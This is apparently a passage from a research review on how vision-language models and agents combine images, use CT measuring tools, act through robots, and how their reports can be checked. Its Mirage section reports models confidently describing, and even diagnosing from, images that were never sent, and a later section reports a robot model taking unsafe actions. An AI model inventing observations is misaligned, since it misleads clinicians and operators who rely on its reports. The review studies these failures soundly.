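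Xun and colleagues' results on All-Angles Bench are better evidence that the benefit can carry over. Training on their 6.9 million examples, most of them spatial questions, raised Qwen3.5-4B's average on eight spatial benchmarks from 49.5% to 59.6% without any geometry. Adding geometry raised it to 62.9%, so training accounts for about three quarters of the total gain. On the multi-view questions of All-Angles Bench, most of the gain came from geometry instead. Training alone raised the score only from 51.3% to 52.0%, and geometry raised it to 57.4%. With the patch tokens alone, the score was 53.2%, so on this benchmark, unlike VSI-Bench, most of the gain depends on adding the camera and register tokens. The complete system combines the views better, but VGGT does much of the combining before the language model receives its input.

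## What this means for trusting agents that act on what they see

In most of the tests so far, a model received a fixed set of images and gave one answer, whereas an agent chooses what to look at. It may open more slices of a CT scan, call a program that measures the liver, or turn a robot's camera towards a shelf. *Agentic perception* means using a model's reading of images to choose its next look, tool call or action.

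Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CT-Flow*, a system in which a model examines chest CT scans with tools, describe such a run as a cycle that repeats until the model answers:

$$s_t \;\rightarrow\; a_t \;\rightarrow\; o_t \;\rightarrow\; s_{t+1}$$

Here $s_t$ is the model's reasoning at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action it takes, and $o_t$ is what the tool returns, such as a slice or a measurement. If the first slice doesn't show enough, the agent can use the tool to get another, which a model with a fixed set of slices can't do.

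But each step also builds on the ones before it. An agent that mistakes a loop of bowel for a mass at the second step may measure the bowel accurately at the third and report the result as the size of a tumour. The mistake also stays in the prompt as a confident statement, and most of the models that Sethuraman and colleagues tested accepted more than half of the false statements about a video.

### Ten readings in a row

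Suppose an agent has to read ten things from images and gets each one right 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that all ten readings are right is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

Other assumptions give quite different figures, even when the agent's first readings are still 90% accurate on average:

| Assumption | All ten right |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 35% |
| Half the runs are easy (98% accuracy), half are hard (82%) | 48% |
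| In each run, the readings are all right or all wrong | 90% |
| Independent errors, and a recheck corrects half of them | 60% |
| The same recheck also overturns 5% of the correct readings | 37% |

When errors cluster in hard runs, more runs are flawless, but each failed run contains more errors. When an error misleads later steps, it makes the failed runs worse but leaves the share of flawless runs at 35%, because flawless runs contain no errors to mislead later steps. This assumes the agent is 90% accurate at each step when all earlier steps were right.

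Rechecking helps to the extent that the second reading doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. A model that looks at the same picture twice may well misread it twice, as Qwen3-VL did when it repeated its single-photograph miscounts in OneScene-Bench. In the last row, rechecking raises the accuracy of each reading only from 90% to 90.5%, because there are nine times as many correct readings that it could wrongly change as errors that it could fix.

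But many tasks don't require ten correct readings. A robot that misjudges a cup's position can notice that its hand is empty and try again.

### CT questions with and without measuring tools

When an agent gives a wrong answer about a scan, it may have misread the scan or misused correct information. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTumorVQA*, built a benchmark to tell these apart. It has 476,000 questions about 9,262 abdominal CT scans, on four levels:

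- **Recognition** questions ask whether something is present, such as a lesion in the liver.
- **Measurement** questions ask for a quantity, such as the volume of an organ or its average density.
- **Visual reasoning** questions combine such facts, for example to decide which kidney is larger.
- **Medical reasoning** questions also need a clinical rule. To decide whether a liver is fatty, for instance, one divides its density by that of the spleen and compares the result with published thresholds.

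The evaluation uses 10,000 multiple-choice questions. A program computed the answers, mostly from outlines of organs and lesions that radiologists had checked. A model can answer directly from the images or work as an agent that takes up to eight steps and calls tools.

The agent has three modes. In the "oracle" mode, the tools return exact values from the radiologists' outlines. In the "predicted" mode, the values come from outlines drawn by TotalSegmentator, an automatic program. In the "vision" mode, the agent can get enlarged views of an organ and look up medical criteria, but it gets no measurements.

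The table shows what happened to Qwen3.5-9B, a small general model, in these and some further conditions.

| Input | Recognition | Measurement | Visual reasoning | Medical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 58.4% | 29.3% | 38.4% | 27.4% |
| Enlarged views, no measurements | 59.7% | 29.5% | 38.6% | 35.0% |
| Images and exact tools | 50.1% | 64.8% | 38.0% | 52.3% |
| The same, with 50% noise in the measurements | 46.2% | 22.1% | 31.1% | 47.6% |
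| Exact measurements, no images | 68.8% | 63.3% | 40.6% | 59.1% |

Guessing gives about 50% on recognition and 25% on measurement, so the model could barely measure anything from the images. Enlarged views didn't improve its measurement, and they lowered the overall scores of two other models, Gemini 3 Flash (by 3.5 points) and the small medical model Meissa-4B (by 6.7 points). Chen and colleagues attribute these drops to the models inventing quantities from the enlarged views. Looking again therefore doesn't help when the model can't extract the information from any view.

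With exact tools, the measurement score rose to 64.8%. The remaining errors can't come from poor perception, because the right number was available on request. Qwen3.5-9B often called the tools with the wrong settings, and it failed to give a usable answer to 12% of all questions. It did better overall when it received the measurements as text, without images or tools (54.4% against 48.5%). Meissa-4B did worse that way, so this result depends on the model.

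The evidence on medical reasoning is less clear. Chen and colleagues conclude that accurate measurement is the bottleneck there too, because exact tools raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 25 points. But when they added noise with a standard deviation of 50%, the model still scored 47.6%, even though its measurement score fell below chance. So most of the gain doesn't depend on accurate numbers. Having any number may have led the model to apply a rule instead of falling back on a default answer. Its 27.4% from images alone was probably no better than guessing, since some of these questions have only two options.

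Tools also introduced new errors. Agents with exact tools ran out of steps on 17% to 18% of the questions, often after repeating the same actions. They used only 1.3% of their tool calls to look up medical criteria, although 19% of the questions needed them. Training Meissa-4B on 20,000 worked examples of tool use cut the share of questions on which it ran out of steps from 18% to 0.2% and raised its overall score from 46.0% to 63.8%. Most of the remaining errors were wrong conclusions from correct measurements.

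The trained Meissa kept most of this improvement with a realistic tool. Using TotalSegmentator's outlines, it retained 22.7 of the 25.6 points it had gained over answering from images alone. The 22.7 figure may be too high, because some questions about lesions may still have used the exact values. A version of Meissa trained on 428,000 ordinary questions and answers scored 66.3% without any tools, so tools are not the only way to raise scores on this benchmark.

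Two practising radiologists answered a sample of 200 questions and scored 45.0% and 54.5%. The more experienced one got only 40% of the measurement questions right. As with the volume questions in NeuroQA, a model's low score on measurement questions doesn't show that it failed at something a person could have done by eye.

The model doesn't learn to combine slices by using the tools either. The volume of a liver depends on every slice that shows it, and the measuring program adds these up before the language model receives any numbers. As with the geometry features from VGGT, the information is combined outside the language model.

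Access to tools also doesn't guarantee good results on chest scans. On 300 questions from the CT-Flow benchmark, GPT-5.2 scored 37.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 43.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 44.0%, all with tools. Hulu-Med-7B scored 47.0% without them. Gu and colleagues report that their trained system called tools successfully 95% of the time, but its two versions answered only 43% to 44% of these questions correctly.

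### When the image never arrives

An agent's camera can disconnect, and a program can drop an image before it reaches the model. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when the image is missing. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 fields, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without any image.

All the models Asadi and colleagues tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time on average, with no sign of doubt. The researchers call such a description a mirage. When they added typical evaluation instructions, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

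The invented findings were often serious. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a patient from a brain MRI, a chest X-ray, a heart tracing, a tissue slide and a photograph of skin, 200 times each, without providing any images. It sometimes reported that the image was missing or that the result was normal, but overall it diagnosed diseases more often, including heart attacks and melanoma.

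Models also score well on benchmarks without the images. Across six benchmarks and four models, they kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. This ratio overstates how much the models can infer from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. On yes/no questions, a model that scores 70% with images would keep 71% of that score by guessing. Some results are well above chance, though. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 44% without images and 61.5% with them, while guessing among the five options would give 20%.

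GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they left the image out without saying so. They suggest that the model uses more hidden cues when it proceeds as if it had an image, although they didn't examine its internal workings. If they are right, a text-only baseline that openly asks for guesses underestimates how many questions a model can answer without the image.

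Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% with images, which is below chance and so can't be a fair measure of its vision. The filter removes questions the model can guess correctly from the text and keeps those where the text leads it to a wrong answer. The researchers advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models involved.

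An agent could continue with its task on the basis of a mirage. If a robot's camera returns no image and the model is asked which shelf the box is on, a mirage would send the robot to a shelf the model made up. If a medical scan is missing, the model could still report a diagnosis, which another program would treat as a finding. *Mirage* tested single questions rather than complete agents, and its models are older than those of late 2026, so it is unclear how often current agents would do this.

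The outcome may also depend on what the broken camera sends. When asked to count objects in a black video, GPT-5.2 nearly always answered "0", whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro usually named an action in one. A frozen camera is harder to catch because it keeps sending a real picture of a scene that may have changed. Ordinary software can handle many of these cases better than the model by checking that an image with a new timestamp has arrived, and stopping the agent if one hasn't.

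### What robots can do

Robots provide some of the best evidence that models can act on what they see, but that evidence rarely separates the ability to combine information across images from other abilities. The benchmark MV-RoboBench, from *Seeing Across Views* (2025), comes close. Half of its eight tasks test understanding of the scene, such as matching an object across cameras or judging which of two objects is nearer. The other half test decisions about actions, such as whether a planned movement is possible or whether an action has succeeded. A model that passes the first half and fails the second can combine views but can't use the result to plan. But the benchmark only tests a model's judgements about robot scenes, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a robot could carry out the task.

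Jeong and colleagues built XVR, a training set of questions about how photographs relate. They took two versions of Qwen3-VL-2B, one of them already trained on XVR, connected each to a component that outputs arm movements, and trained both on the same simulated kitchen tasks. The XVR-trained version succeeded 13 percentage points more often on average.

The three tasks differ in which cameras show the target. Only the robot's wrist camera shows the coffee machine's button. The left and right cameras show the microwave's controls, but the wrist camera does not, and training on XVR helped most on this task. In the third task, the robot moves one of 64 kinds of object from a cabinet to the counter.

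This is good evidence that the training is useful, but weaker evidence that the robot combines views. For the coffee machine, the robot has to pick the one camera that shows the button. For the microwave, either side camera might be enough. Half of XVR's images come from robot recordings, so the model may also have benefited from seeing more robot images. Training a version on the same images with single-view questions would help settle this, as would covering one camera at a time. Jeong and colleagues tested the arm only in simulation.

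The most capable recent systems succeed at some tasks and fail completely at others. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid with a camera in its head. They had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, could keep notes and code from them, and then attempted each task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, including every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry to stay in the washing machine.

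Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 achieved 96% success in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, where a humanoid robot picked metal brackets from bins and placed them in containers in the right order. A second model kept track of the sequence. Google did not disclose the number of attempts or the length of the trial, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If the 96% applies to single brackets, a container of ten would be entirely right about 66% of the time. Success on other tasks ranged from 93% for closing a toolbox to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

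General language models are also improving quickly on real robots. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2% of attempts at 16 two-armed tasks, such as finding a hidden marker pen, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). Across the five robot benchmarks tracked in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the share of tasks on which the best system succeeds in at least four out of five attempts rose from 25% to 43% within three months. Most tasks on real robots remain below that success rate.

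### Why a robot can succeed when a model fails integration tests

An integration test requires a model to combine several views, but a robot can often avoid doing so. Given two photographs of a room, for example, a model has to work out which chairs appear in both. A robot can instead turn its head or walk to a place from which it sees all the chairs at once. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra moved its camera deliberately to get the view it needed for its next action. This is a real skill, but it replaces a question about several views with an easier one about a single view.

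A robot also gets feedback from its own movements. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra sometimes revised its judgement of where something was after seeing the result of a movement. This evidence comes from selected attempts, but it is consistent with the arithmetic above, because a movement that misses its target is a much more independent check than a second look at the same picture.

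When a language model operates a robot, other software may do the hardest part of the task. Researchers at Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a controller trained for the purpose. The Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) similarly found that the model was better at making useful decisions about a task than at controlling the robot reliably. A success rate measures the whole system, so it can't show how well the language model combines images.

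Familiar surroundings also help. A robot needs to map little of the scene to find a bracket in a known bin or a key on a piano with evenly spaced keys. Notes from practice can also supply distances that the model would otherwise have to estimate. The same robot could do much worse in a building where it has to remember what was behind it.

A failed task also doesn't prove that a model failed to combine what it saw. Loading a dishwasher takes a precise grip and a clear path for the hand, so a model with a perfect map of the kitchen could still drop the plate.

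The comparison between robot results and integration test results is also uneven because many of the integration tests used older models. No study here tests the same current model on both a robot task and an integration test of the same scene. Such a study would show whether success on the task depends on combining views.

### Checking what an agent reports

The simplest check is to have the agent name the frames or slices behind its answer, so that a person or a program can look at them. Gu and colleagues applied a version of this check to their training data, keeping an example only if rerunning the tools on the original scan reproduced every observation and the final answer was correct. This rules out invented slices. A log of the images that reached the model would also show when it had described an image it never received.

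A genuine citation still doesn't show that the answer depended on the cited slice. A model can answer from expectation and then find a slice that fits, and *Mirage* showed that its description can be fluent and detailed either way. Citations also provide little support for a negative finding. If an agent reports no nodules in a lung, readers need to know which slices it never opened.

Running the agent again without the decisive evidence directly tests whether it relied on that evidence, as the organ-erasure experiments did for CT models. In a companion study to *Mirage*, a controlling program compared several heart-imaging models' answers with their answers to altered questions and to the same questions without images. Asadi and colleagues report that this eliminated mirages from the combined system's answers without reducing diagnostic accuracy, although the individual models still produced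 them.

Such a rerun can be hard to interpret for a single patient. Most scans are normal, so an agent that correctly reports a normal scan may give the same answer without seeing it. Removing all the images at once also can't show whether the agent combined them, because an agent that used only one of four views would lose that view too. Removing the views one at a time is more informative, unless they overlap so much that any one of them provides the same evidence as the others. An agent can also misread the evidence even when its answer depends on the right images.

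Another option is to compare what the agent concludes from different views. If it places a box on the left-hand shelf from one camera and on the right-hand shelf from another, at least one reading is wrong. But current models are unreliable at spotting such conflicts themselves, and in OneScene-Bench they did no better than chance. On XVR's task of finding the one view in which a marked point is misplaced, GPT-5 scored 68.6% and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model specialised for robots, scored 50.0%. Both scored well below people and the small model that Jeong and colleagues trained on XVR.

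A small specialised checker might therefore do this job better than a large general agent. But Jeong and colleagues tested theirs on marked points in prepared questions, and have not yet shown that it can monitor an agent at work. Comparing views also misses any error that occurs in every view, such as when the agent confuses two boxes that look identical from all sides.

Of these checks, separate measuring tools have the strongest test results, which come from DeepTumorVQA. They can supply a quantity that the model can't read from the images, and a person can inspect the outline used to calculate it. But their errors carry over into the answer. Noise of only 10% reduced Qwen3.5-9B's measurement score from 64.8% to 39.6%, and Chen and colleagues found that the spacing of the answer options did not explain this drop. A measuring tool also can't detect that the agent has chosen the wrong organ.

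A second model can judge whether a robot's action has worked. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports 91.3% accuracy at finding the moment something happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of just under a second. An error of that size may be small enough for starting the next task but too large for preventing a spill. If the second model uses the same camera as the first, it has the same blind spots.

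These checks take time, which matters more for a robot than for a scan, because a CT volume stays the same while an agent measures it again. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that on real robots, GPT-6 Astra could no longer easily use extra steps to raise its success rate, because of safety limits, mechanical limits and the need to act in real time. Some mistakes can also cause harm before an agent has time to recheck. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, the researchers had to stop their trials on a real robot because of unsafe actions, although the same model had ranked above 40 published systems on the benchmark, with a 22% success rate.
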